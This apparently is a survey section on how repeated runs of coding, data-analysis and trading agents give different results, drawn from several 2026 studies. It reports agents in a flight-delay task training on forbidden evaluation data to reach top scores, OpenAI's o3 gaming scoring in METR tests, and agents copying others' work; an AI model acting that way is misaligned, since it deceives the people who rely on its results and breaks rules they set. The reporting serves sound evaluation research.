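In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding on the 60 triage cases, without reruns. Letting the models answer in prose instead of forcing them to choose a letter raised a small Gemma model's accuracy by 16.7 points and lowered a larger one's by 10.0.

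A developer can also freeze the scaffold's instructions, though not what the shop's customers write. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a frozen prompt is only one of many equivalent wordings. Freezing it makes a result easier to reproduce but doesn't measure how sensitive the result is to wording.

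## Repeated runs of coding and data-analysis agents

A coding agent can fix a bug on one run and fail on the next, even with the same instructions and the temperature set to zero. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, mostly bug reports. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, then edits the code. The run succeeds if the edited code passes a set of automated tests.

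### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 issues

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds, testing each combination at temperature zero and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. One scaffold, nano-agent, is the researchers' own minimal program. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models.

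For each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A team that ran Qwen3-32B once in R2E-Gym could have reported a score anywhere from 21.4 to 26.4 percent. The table gives the average score in R2E-Gym and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
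| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The scores varied at least as much at temperature zero. With only ten runs, the standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so this isn't good evidence that they varied more. DeepSWE-preview also lost 15 points of accuracy at temperature zero.

Greedy decoding mostly delays the first difference between runs. When DeepSWE-preview worked in nano-agent, two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0, both very near the start of the run.

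Bjarnason and colleagues trace one such case, a request to change how the web framework Django loops over the pages of a long list. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

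This answers the question that the rounding experiments left open, because here a change of wording at temperature zero was followed by a different action and a different verdict. It doesn't show that the wording determined the outcome. The runs could also have diverged at many later steps, and a run that began with the narrow search might still have put the method in the right place. Testing this would require restarting the agent many times from each of the two sentences and comparing the success rates.

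The overall score also understates how much results on individual tasks vary between runs. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, pass@1 was 34.4 percent, pass@5 was 52.9 percent and pass^5 was 15.5 percent. In a typical set of five runs, the agent solved 15.5 percent of the tasks every time, 47.1 percent never, and 37.4 percent (about 187 tasks) only sometimes. The standard deviation of the total number solved was only 7 or 8 tasks, because the tasks gained in one run roughly cancel those lost. This makes the total more useful for a leaderboard, but doesn't make the agent more reliable for a developer who has one bug to fix.

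Devstral-2 in nano-agent did better, with a pass@1 of 63.5 percent and mixed results on 27 percent of tasks. The largest gain from retrying was 24.9 points, the difference between pass@1 and pass@5 for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. (The paper's introduction describes this figure as the gap between the best and worst cases, but for DeepSWE-preview that gap alone is 37.4 points.)

All three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and newer models have since surpassed them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites an agent that succeeded in 97.8 percent of its attempts on a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. An agent that succeeds this often can have mixed results on very few tasks, so the percentages above are a poor guide to current agents on the same kind of task, though the variation could return on harder tasks.

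### One task, 52 runs per pairing

A team using a coding agent on its own project may care how good the result is as well as whether it passes. *Identical Runs, Different Results* measures this on one machine-learning job. The agent gets a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and tries to improve it in up to 40 experiments. The program's score is its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks late flights above punctual ones, on one million flights that the agent never sees. The starting program scores 0.715.

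The 584 runs come from three experiments. The main experiment paired each of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings, for a total of 312 runs.

Every run that obeyed the rules improved the program, but by very different amounts. The average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, while the median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107. The intraclass correlation calculated from the published averages and standard deviations is about 0.08, which means about 8 percent of the variance came from real differences between pairings, compared with 63 percent in the simulated export shop. The 8 percent figure is low partly because the three scaffolds had the highest averages in an earlier round, so their scores were likely to be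 close together.

Costs varied too. Three runs of Hermes on the same job, in the earlier round, cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices.

### Rule-breaking in some runs

Under the written rules, the agent could train on 100,000 flights and use another 100,000 only to evaluate its progress. In five of the 312 runs, it broke the rules by also training on the evaluation flights. In five others, its program broke them by computing features from the batch of flights it had to predict, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch.

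These ten runs included the seven highest scores. The top one reached 0.829, while the best run that obeyed the rules reached 0.770.

No agent saw the hidden flights, so the high scores didn't come from a leaked test. Training on the evaluation flights probably improved the predictions because it added data from the same year as the hidden flights. A company might still have a good reason for the rule, since it may lack permission to train on certain records or may need them untouched to check the finished program.

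A short trial would easily miss this behaviour. Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash, the pairing with the most violations, broke the rules in 5 of 52 runs, so a single trial run would show no violation 90 percent of the time. Selecting the highest-scoring run would favour rule-breaking, because four of those five runs had trained on the evaluation flights and outscored every rule-abiding run of the same pairing. If a team ran this pairing ten times and kept the program with the highest score on the hidden flights, it would choose a rule-breaking one at least 55 percent of the time (1 − (48/52)¹⁰).

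Agents also break rules intermittently on other tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* reports that in 2025 METR, an independent evaluator, caught OpenAI's o3 gaming the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts at one set of tasks.

The paper recommends making violations impossible where that is practical. For example, the agent could send its predictions to a program that returns only a score, so it never has the evaluation labels to train on. The paper's own audit, done after the runs, traced where those labels went in every delivered program, and a person read each suspicious case. Such an audit can miss violations that nobody thought to look for.

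### Choosing a program and ranking agents

Running the agent several times is still worthwhile if the team rejects rule-breaking programs before it compares scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates what a team would get by keeping the compliant program with the best score on the evaluation flights.

| Attempts | Median score on hidden flights | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
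| 1 | 0.741 | 0.722 | 0.759 |
| 3 | 0.749 | 0.736 | 0.764 |
| 10 | 0.755 | 0.746 | 0.766 |

Extra attempts raise the low end much more than the high end, so they mainly protect against a bad run. Three attempts cost roughly $2 before the audit.

Three runs per pairing of model and scaffold are too few to show which pairing is best. When two scaffolds on the same model are compared by their average over three runs each, the weaker one comes out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of possible draws. Reliably telling them apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each, by the usual sample-size calculation.

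The same three runs are enough to pick the best of their three programs but not to estimate the agent's average score. A finished program's score is almost fixed. Retraining changes it by about 0.0002, and the limited number of hidden flights adds an error of about 0.0005, both tiny compared with the differences between runs. The agent's average has to be estimated from runs that differ a lot, so three runs are a poor basis for predicting the next fifty.

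This selection rule was designed after the scores were known and was tested on only one task. Much of what the agents found was also specific to 2006. When the same programs were applied to flights from the following year, the average gain over the starting program fell from 0.028 to 0.009, the benefit of three attempts over one fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022, and 33 of 446 compliant programs did worse than the starting program.

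### The same failure every time

Picking the best of several attempts helps only when at least one is good. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) looked for bugs that an agent gets wrong on every run. Four models each attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times at temperature 0.5 in the same minimal scaffold.

| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five fixes submitted and none passing |
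|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

If a task counts as solved when any of three runs passes, GPT-5's success rate rises from 44 to 58 percent and Claude's from 65 to 74 percent. This approach requires tests that can identify the correct fix, and it doesn't help with the 19 tasks that GPT-5 failed in every run.

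One of these repeated failures involved a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, which silently converted one type of data into another. The correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps. An operator watching these runs would have seen the agent finish every time with the same interpretation of the problem.

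Mehta's broader claim, that an agent's wrong fixes for a task are nearly identical from run to run, has weaker support. If true, it would mean that the agent settles on one misreading. Textual overlap between wrong fixes for the same bug averaged 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated bugs. But two attempts at one bug will usually edit the same part of the same file, so they should overlap far more than attempts at different bugs even if the agent has misread nothing. A better comparison is with the similarity across runs of a model's fixes in general, which averaged 0.29 for GPT-5, against 0.27 for its repeated failures. If the two figures use the same measure, as seems likely, GPT-5's wrong fixes were no more alike than its fixes in general.

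Some tasks also landed in the last column by bad luck, since an agent that fixes a bug 20 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of failing five times in a row. But luck can't explain most of the pattern. On most tasks, all five runs passed or none did, and eight of the 50 tasks were not solved by any model on any run. When Mehta had agents state their understanding of the bug before editing, the success rate changed by less than two percentage points for both models tested. So agents do fail repeatedly on the same tasks, but good evidence that they repeatedly misread the bug exists only in particular cases, such as Astropy.

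An agent that fails steadily can also look consistent in a summary table. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve code without changing what it does, for instance by adding documentation or simplifying the logic. It ran eight configurations five times on each of 188 tasks. The most consistent was a minimal scaffold with GPT-4.1. In every run, 98.4 percent of its outputs were valid code, 4.8 percent of those passed the checks that the program still worked as required, and the average improvement among them was exactly zero. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, was less consistent but clearly preferable, since between 67.1 and 71.9 percent of its valid outputs passed the same checks.

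Among outputs that passed, the improvement scores of the five better configurations varied little, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points. Xue and colleagues conclude that most of the variation comes earlier, from whether the agent produces working code. But like the SWE-bench totals, these averages could hide changes in individual results.

### Different conclusions from one dataset

A bug fix usually has tests to pass, but there is often no equivalent when an agent analyses data to answer a research question. Two runs of the agent can reach opposite conclusions without either containing an obvious mistake.

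In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave language models a realistic data-analysis task in 48 configurations of model, prompt and temperature, and ran each configuration ten times. Comparing runs within a configuration isolates run-to-run inconsistency. Even at temperature zero, some estimates led to different conclusions about the same question. Cui and Alexander recommend running any such analysis several times and reporting the distribution of results.

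Some of this variation arises because agents have to guess at unstated choices. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents were given a published study to reproduce from international survey data, and the article left some choices unstated. For example, it did not explain how its authors had matched education codes between years, or how they had handled the value 999,996 in the household income column, which meant "no answer" in one survey year. Agents settled these points differently on different runs, and the number of respondents in the analysis shifted by up to about 1,000. The original authors' code specifies all of these choices. This kind of variation is easy to fix by giving the agent the missing instructions.

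Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a much larger experiment on ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They had 150 Claude Code agents, 100 using Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6, independently test the same six hypotheses about the market. They kept each agent in an isolated container because, in trial runs without isolation, some agents had found and copied others' work.

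One hypothesis concerned trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1 percent a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 percent. Both can be true because rising share prices can increase the dollar total even as fewer shares change hands. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95 percent of the variance among the agents' estimates. The middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that had made the same choice it spanned only 0.25. Specifying the measure in the question would therefore have removed most of the variation.

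Other disagreements are harder to settle by wording the question better. Some agents measured market efficiency by the correlation between successive price changes. Those that kept the correlation's sign found a decline of about 0.6 percent a year, while those that used its absolute value found a rise of about 1.6 percent.

### Separating reruns from changes of model or prompt

Much of the disagreement among these 150 agents came from the difference between the two models, so they should not all be counted as reruns. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used correlations, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. By the pairwise formula, two Sonnet agents would choose different measures about 23 percent of the time, two Opus agents never would, and a Sonnet agent and an Opus agent would differ at least 87 percent of the time. Someone who reran only Opus would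 see perfect agreement and might not realize that the agents could have chosen another measure.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, varied the model and the instructions. They collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets from four models with five personas. The personas ranged from an analyst who thinks the hypothesis is implausible to one explicitly encouraged to search for supporting results. Switching from the skeptical persona to the encouraged one raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

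These differences aren't run-to-run inconsistency, and most aren't prompt sensitivity either, because an instruction to search for support changes the task. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used a similar design, giving agents personas with different beliefs, and the agents' findings tended to agree with those beliefs.

An agent that gives the same result on every rerun may still give a different one when the prompt changes. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each selected exactly the same set of genes every time they received the same prompt. Between two similar wordings of the prompt, Claude's selections still overlapped completely and ChatGPT's overlapped by 0.85, but Gemini's overlapped by only 0.15. Some of the paper's rewordings changed the emphasis as well as the wording, for example from the size of an effect to its statistical significance.

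### Compared with human analysts

Human researchers disagree in much the same way. In the best-known example, which Bertran and colleagues describe, 29 teams received the same data on football referees and tested whether players with darker skin were more likely to get red cards. Twenty of the teams found a significant effect. In another project, 73 teams studying immigration and social policy disagreed about the direction of the effect.

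Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on one in which 164 human teams analysed the same market data. The agents varied less than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend by the same statistical method, and none calculated relative changes from one period to the next, as 58 percent of the human teams had. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have steered the agents towards a trend. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement among agents like agreement among independent experts.

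Agents given personas can come closer to the range of human estimates. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reports that its agents, using data that 42 human teams had analysed, reproduced 72 percent of the gap between the estimates of ideologically different teams.

These comparisons are inexact. Human teams differ in training, habits and beliefs, so their closest equivalent is a mixture of models and personas. Rerunning one agent is more like asking one researcher to start again with no memory of the first attempt, which the human studies didn't do. They show that disagreement among analysts is normal, but not that one person would be as inconsistent as an agent on the same analysis.

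### Selecting an analysis

Three programs that predict flight delays can be tested on flights withheld from them, so keeping the best one works. Choosing the most striking of three data analyses, however, is a well-known way to produce false findings. If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5 percent chance of finding one anyway, ten independent analyses have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false finding. Analyses of the same data aren't independent, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 5 percent if the analyses differ at all.

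An agent can also search for a significant result within a single run. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no effect and asked them for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time. The instruction encourages such a search, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents behave when given a neutral request.

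Gunsilius and colleagues point out that researchers can replay an agent's whole search, which they can't do with a person's, and they use this to construct a corrected significance test. The correction works for agents that select their analyses in a stable way, so results from an agent whose way of searching keeps changing are harder to correct.

### Which differences tests and reviewers miss

Software teams seldom use an agent's first attempt without running tests and reading the changes, so many of the inconsistencies described above would matter less in practice. Tests would have caught the syntax error in the Django run before it did any harm. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) supports this view, since it found that agents' code, once verified, was nearly as good a basis for later work as code written by people.

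In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents developed software in stages while independent tests stayed hidden from them. An agent's own final test barely predicted whether its code would pass the hidden tests. Among agents on the same stage of the same task, 52.9 percent passed the hidden tests when their own final test had passed, and 47.9 percent did when it had failed. Agents also failed to notice errors from an earlier stage in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure.

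*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested agents on chains of twenty requests taken from real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests when given them one at a time completed only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes that nobody had noticed. Agents acting as reviewers could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

Independent tests are much better at catching code that doesn't work, but a run can score higher on them by breaking a rule. The programs that scored highest on the million hidden flights had trained on forbidden data, which was discovered only by inspecting the code. Tests also can't distinguish between programs that perform equally well now but will perform differently next year. They may also miss unnecessary changes, which can pass if they are harmless but still have to be maintained. When Mehta gave agents reports of bugs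 that were already fixed, all four models still edited the correct code in 60 to 90 percent of runs.

Data analyses can pass review and still disagree. Reports in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reached opposing conclusions, yet 86 percent passed an AI review of their methods and 78 percent satisfied a majority of human experts. The reviewers weren't necessarily careless, since most of the reports were individually defensible. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor that rejected a third of their analyses, including some with invented results, but the remaining ones still disagreed. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 42 percent of agents changed their measure after written AI reviews, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same.

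Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread by 80 to 99 percent among those that switched to a common type of measure. Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to copying. For trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

One proposed alternative is for one agent to list the defensible choices, another to reject the invalid ones, and a program to run all the remaining combinations. This makes the disagreement visible, but the list depends on the model. When a second company's model repeated the procedure on ten published papers, it reached the same overall verdict as the first on six. On one of the others, the published conclusion held in 10 percent of the first model's combinations and 46 percent of the second's, because the second model never included a control that the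 first applied throughout. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies a related method to several hundred papers, but it analyses each only once and acknowledges that it is unknown how much a repeat would change the results.

A reviewer who reads that trading volume fell by 4.6 percent a year may find no error in the report, because the report is correct. The reviewer will discover the 6.1 percent rise only by asking how the agent measured volume, or if somebody runs the analysis again.

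## Repeated runs of trading agents, in simulation and in use

Every run of a trading agent gets an exact score in money, but the score depends on unpredictable price moves as well as the agent's decisions. A good score is therefore weaker evidence about the agent than a passed software test. Running the agent several times on the same price history removes the market as a source of variation, so any difference between runs comes from the agent or from the computers that serve its model.

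### Five runs through a year of Bitcoin prices

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on daily Bitcoin prices from 2025. For each day, a model received the past 30 days of prices and trading volumes, with some common technical indicators, and chose to buy, hold or sell. Buying put all the money into Bitcoin and selling turned it all into cash, with no trading costs. Each model went through the year five times at temperature zero and five times at 0.7.

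At temperature zero, the appendix gives a pairwise agreement of 88 percent for GPT-5.2 and 0.36 to 0.48 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 was clearly steadier, but the two figures can't be on the same scale. When five runs aren't unanimous, at most four can agree, which means at most 6 of the 10 pairs match. GPT-5.2's runs disagreed on 39.9 percent of days, so its pairwise agreement can be at most 0.601 + 0.399 × 0.6, or 84 percent, which is below the reported 88 percent.

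The 88 percent fits another measure, the average share of runs that took the day's most common action. Gemini 3 Pro's score on that measure would be 61 percent, a figure that the appendix also gives and that otherwise contradicts the 0.36 to 0.48. It's possible to convert one scale to the other. On a day when the runs split four to one or three to two, pairwise agreement is 0.2 lower than the share taking the most common action. The table uses this to estimate pairwise agreement at temperature zero. (Some three-way splits would lower it slightly. A dash marks a figure that the appendix doesn't state.)

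| Model | Runs taking the most common action | Days with any disagreement | Estimated pairwise agreement | "Hold" share of actions | Range of final returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 40% | 80% | about 80% | −20% to +5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | – | – | about 80% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | 54% | 73% | 75–80% | −40% to +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 66% | 66% | about 75% | −30% to +10% |
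| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 88% | 58% | 55–60% | −40% to −10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 96% | 42% | – | −50% to about 0% |

The estimate for Gemini 3 Pro falls in the middle of the published range, which suggests that the conversion is right.

Frequent "hold" decisions inflate all these agreement figures. Two runs that choose at random, holding 80 percent of the time and buying and selling 10 percent each, would agree on 66 percent of days (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). GPT-5.2's actual agreement of 80 percent is 14 points above that. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which held about 75 percent of the time, random choice would give 59 percent, only 7 points below its actual agreement. Grok 4.1 Fast traded more often, so random choice would give only about 44 percent. Its actual agreement is also 14 points above the random figure, although it is far lower than GPT-5.2's.

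Two runs can also choose the same action on a given day while owning different assets. Suppose both start in cash, one buys Bitcoin on a Monday while the other holds, and both then answer "hold" for 60 days. They agree on 60 of 61 days, but only one owns Bitcoin during that time. This is probably why GPT-5.2's final returns still ranged over about 25 points. With DeepSeek V3.2 at temperature 0.7, the share of runs taking the most common action fell from 84 to 68 percent, yet the final returns moved closer together, all ending between −10 and −30 percent.

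Other figures in the appendix also conflict. It refers to seven models but lists six. DeepSeek's best run at temperature zero ends at +10 percent in one passage and +40 percent in another. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement falls from 79 to 71 percent at the higher temperature in one passage but rises from 78 to 79 percent in another, so it's unclear whether temperature zero helped. The main result still holds, since every model's runs differed at temperature zero, but I wouldn't rely much on any single number.

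### Causes that the experiment didn't vary

Zhang and colleagues attribute the instability to how language models make decisions. A model has no memory of its earlier trades. It has to turn smoothly changing prices into one of three actions, so a small move in an indicator can change its answer. It also labels each day separately instead of planning for the long run, and nothing in the program stops it from trading too often.

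These explanations are plausible, but the appendix's experiments only repeated runs and varied the temperature. Testing the effect of memory, for example, would mean running the agent with and without a record of its past trades.

The proposed causes also explain why an agent reverses its trades from day to day better than they explain why reruns differ. A model with no memory may well buy on Monday and sell on Tuesday because prices have changed slightly. But a rerun uses the same prices, so a model with no memory and no randomness would repeat every trade. Differences between reruns must come from something else, such as sampling or rounding. Sensitivity to small changes could then amplify those differences when two actions are nearly tied.

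Path dependence may also matter less here than in other agents. The appendix describes a prompt made up of market data, so an early trade would change what the run owns but not what the model reads the next day. (The proposed remedy, which has the model write a trading program once instead of choosing every day, comes up in a later section, as does the consensus method of *TrustTrade* (2026).)

### Replaying the same decisions

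Most trading agents read their own portfolio before each decision. This makes it hard to measure how much slow or costly trading reduces an agent's returns. If an agent trades under ideal conditions in one run and poor ones in another, its decisions also differ, partly by chance and partly because its portfolio is different.

*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) measured how far such runs diverge. Five models, two from DeepSeek and three from the GLM family, traded two assets over 24 simulated periods in which prices ended higher than they began. In half of the 900 runs, every order went through immediately and in full. In the other half, orders took effect one step late, could use only a small part of the market's volume, and cost more. Each run in one half was paired with a run in the other that had the same model and opening prompt.

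The first responses matched word for word in 44.9 percent of the 450 pairs, and the full sequence of 24 decisions matched in 19.8 percent. The second average is misleading because all the matches came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most extreme case of the "hold" problem, which hardly ever traded. The full sequence matched in 89 of its 90 pairs and in none of the 360 pairs from the other four models.

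The paired runs are close to pure reruns only at the first response, when both have the same prompt and nobody has traded yet. After that, orders go through differently, the portfolios diverge, and even a deterministic agent might respond differently. Of the pairs that ended up with different decisions, 61 percent already differed at the first response, so trading conditions can't have started the difference. In the other 39 percent, the difference could have started with either trading conditions or the agent's own inconsistency.

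To isolate the effect of trading conditions, Xue recorded every response from each run and fed the same recording through both simulators. The decisions were then identical, so only order execution could change the result. Poor conditions lowered the total return by 1.7 percentage points on average (95 percent interval 1.2 to 2.3), from an average of 16.4 percent under ideal ones. Comparing the original pairs directly would have given 1.35 points, with an interval nearly twice as wide (0.25 to 2.4).

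The drawback of this precision is that the replay continues unchanged whatever happens. A live agent that saw an order only partly filled might try again or give up, but the replay leaves out that reaction. It measures the mechanical cost of worse trading and, by design, can't measure inconsistency.

### Agents trading in live markets

The largest record of trading agents in actual use comes from DX Research Group, a company that ran two fleets of them. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (T.J., 2026) introduced the first fleet, in which 3,505 agents traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. They all used the same Qwen model, with settings and instructions from their users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) adds a second fleet of 500 to 599 agents, which traded from June to August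 2026, mostly with imaginary money at real prices.

Live trading can't be rerun exactly, because each moment happens once, but it does show how alike the agents behave. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in the first fleet (45%) bought the same token within an hour. Any randomness in their individual choices didn't prevent this crowding.

Some behaviour was very steady. In the second fleet, the typical position was five times as large as the money backing it in both calm and volatile markets, and the user's risk setting strongly influenced the multiple. The list of assets shown to agents also affected their choices. They picked the third-ranked rising asset, the last on the list, 1.75 times as often as the fourth. An agent's choice of asset may therefore vary while the size of its bet and the list it picks from stay the same.

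Neither fleet showed any skill at predicting prices. The median agent in the first fleet ended with about half its starting money. Over four days, agents in the second fleet made money on 41 percent of their completed trades, compared with 50 percent for human traders on the same exchange.

In a separate replay, Barton and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models real situations saved from the second fleet. In 280 cases, they removed the option of staying out of the market and asked for a decision three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction (betting on a rise or a fall) in 35 percent of these cases, and the Qwen models did so in about 90 to 95 percent.

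A case counts as changed if any of the three answers differs, so these percentages would rise with more repeats. A rough conversion assumes that each model has one most likely answer per case, gives it with the same probability each time, and rarely repeats any other answer. Under these assumptions, Claude Fable 5 gives its most likely answer about 87 percent of the time (0.87³ ≈ 0.65), and the Qwen models about 37 to 46 percent of the time. All the models would probably have looked more consistent with the option to stay out, for the same reason that "hold" raises agreement.

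The settings may not have been equal either. Barton and colleagues give the temperature as 0.6, but Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface accepts only 1.0 on models this recent. If Claude Fable 5 ran at 1.0, its lead in consistency is more impressive. Running it on all 416 situations also cost $203.61, compared with $8.25 for the cheaper Qwen model.

### Did the changed choices cost anything?

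Barton and colleagues found no measurable loss from this inconsistency. Each model's decisions fell short of the best available trade by an average of 2.63 to 2.64 percentage points. They reasonably point out that several trades can satisfy the same instruction, so a changed choice isn't necessarily wrong.

In the same replay, however, the models' choices were no better than random, scoring between 0.486 and 0.508 on a scale where random picking scores 0.5. If a model picks one asset on the first run and another on the second, the average cost of the switch is the expected return of the first minus the expected return of the second. When the model's choices are no better than random, that difference averages out to zero, so switching doesn't lower its average return, however often it happens.

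So this null result can't show that inconsistency is harmless. A useful test needs a setting where some choices are predictably better than others and the model can usually identify the better ones. Such settings may be rare in liquid markets. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models on historical US stock prices and found that their trades did about as well as picking a random stock from the same sector on the same day. A refund agent is a much better test because the policy determines which customers should get refunds.

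An average also hides how unequal the results can be. When Barton and colleagues compared agents running on byte-identical templates, the results were roughly $3,500 apart. They warn researchers that any smaller difference between two templates is noise. For users with real deposits, a gap that size could mean the difference between a profit and a loss. They don't say how many agents or how much capital the figure covers, so it can't be converted to a percentage.

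The $3,500 may also partly reflect live agents acting at different times, not just the model's randomness. In one comparison, two agents were identical except that their schedules were 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21.

The replay leaves out another possible cost, that of switching between assets. Each repeat starts from the same frozen situation, but a live agent that chooses a different asset every few minutes has to pay to switch. The first fleet paid 2.3 percent on every trade. At that rate, an agent that kept switching would lose money even if all the assets were equally good.

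### More reruns, same market

Wang's experiment compares rerun variation with the differences between models. It covers 91 backtests (simulations of trading on past prices) in three periods: a crash and rebound in 2020, a falling market in 2022 and a rising one in 2026. Two runs of the same model in the same period with different seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart.

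Reruns with the same seed still differed by 5.4 points, which makes sense because the seed controlled the aliases that hid the companies' names in some runs but didn't fix the model's own random draws. Some reruns also followed small code changes, which may have added a little to the difference.

If the returns are roughly normally distributed, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6. Detecting a true difference of 8.7 points between two models then takes only five runs of each, by the earlier sample-size formula (15.7 × 4.6² / 8.7² = 4.4, rounded up). However, those runs would show only which model did better between January and November 2026.

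Investors care more about whether a model will do well in future. To assess this, Wang estimates each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the run would have earned from its exposure to the whole market and to styles such as growth stocks. A single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percent a year, because prices are noisy and each run covers only about a year. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. With that standard error, reliably detecting a true alpha of 3 percent a year would take about 45 years of trading, since (2.80 × 7.2 / 3)² ≈ 45.

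Running the agent a hundred times on the 2026 prices wouldn't solve this, because every run would face the same market surprises. It would only average out the agent's random choices. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, make the general point that extra reruns don't create independent market histories. The arithmetic for market periods and runs is the same as for tasks and runs.

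Results can differ far more between periods than between reruns. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveTrade*, ran the same GPT-5-mini agent three times in each of three months of 2025. It returned 1.89 ± 0.15 percent in January, −5.06 ± 0.66 percent in April and 4.15 ± 0.52 percent in September. Someone who had rerun only January would have been right to conclude that the agent was consistent between runs, but wrong to expect a profit every month. The reruns by Pan and colleagues have the same limitation, because they covered only one simulated market.

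How much reruns vary depends on how the agent can divide its money. Returns differed between reruns by less than a point when the agent could spread its money over 15 large companies and cash for a month, by about 5 points in Wang's portfolios of up to 10 stocks over most of a year, and by tens of points when the only choice was all Bitcoin or all cash. The markets and periods also differed, so this comparison is loose. But an all-or-nothing rule turns a small disagreement between runs into a large difference in returns, and a limit on position size would reduce that difference without making the model more consistent.

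Reruns can make a result less trustworthy if a researcher reports only the best one. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. A researcher who picks the combination with the best average is choosing among 12 candidates, while one who picks the best single run is choosing among 60. If all the combinations were equally good and runs varied as much as Wang's, the best average would be about 3 points too high and the best single run about 11 points too high. None of the 16 published studies that Xu and colleagues assessed on this point both guarded properly against such selection and reported the spread over at least three complete runs.

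### What one live contest can prove

Public contests between trading agents usually run each model once. ThinkAdvisor (2026), a trade publication for financial advisers, describes Alpha Arena, in which eight AI systems competed in four live contests. Most systems in such contests lost money, and they made very different decisions when given the same instructions. With one run per model, readers cannot tell how much of the difference between models would also have appeared between two runs of the same model.

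A live contest has an important advantage over a backtest because models can't have learned the outcomes in training. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in parts of 2022, without giving it any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. A good backtest result for 2022 might therefore partly reflect memory. But nobody can rerun a live contest, so a model released later can't trade the same days live.

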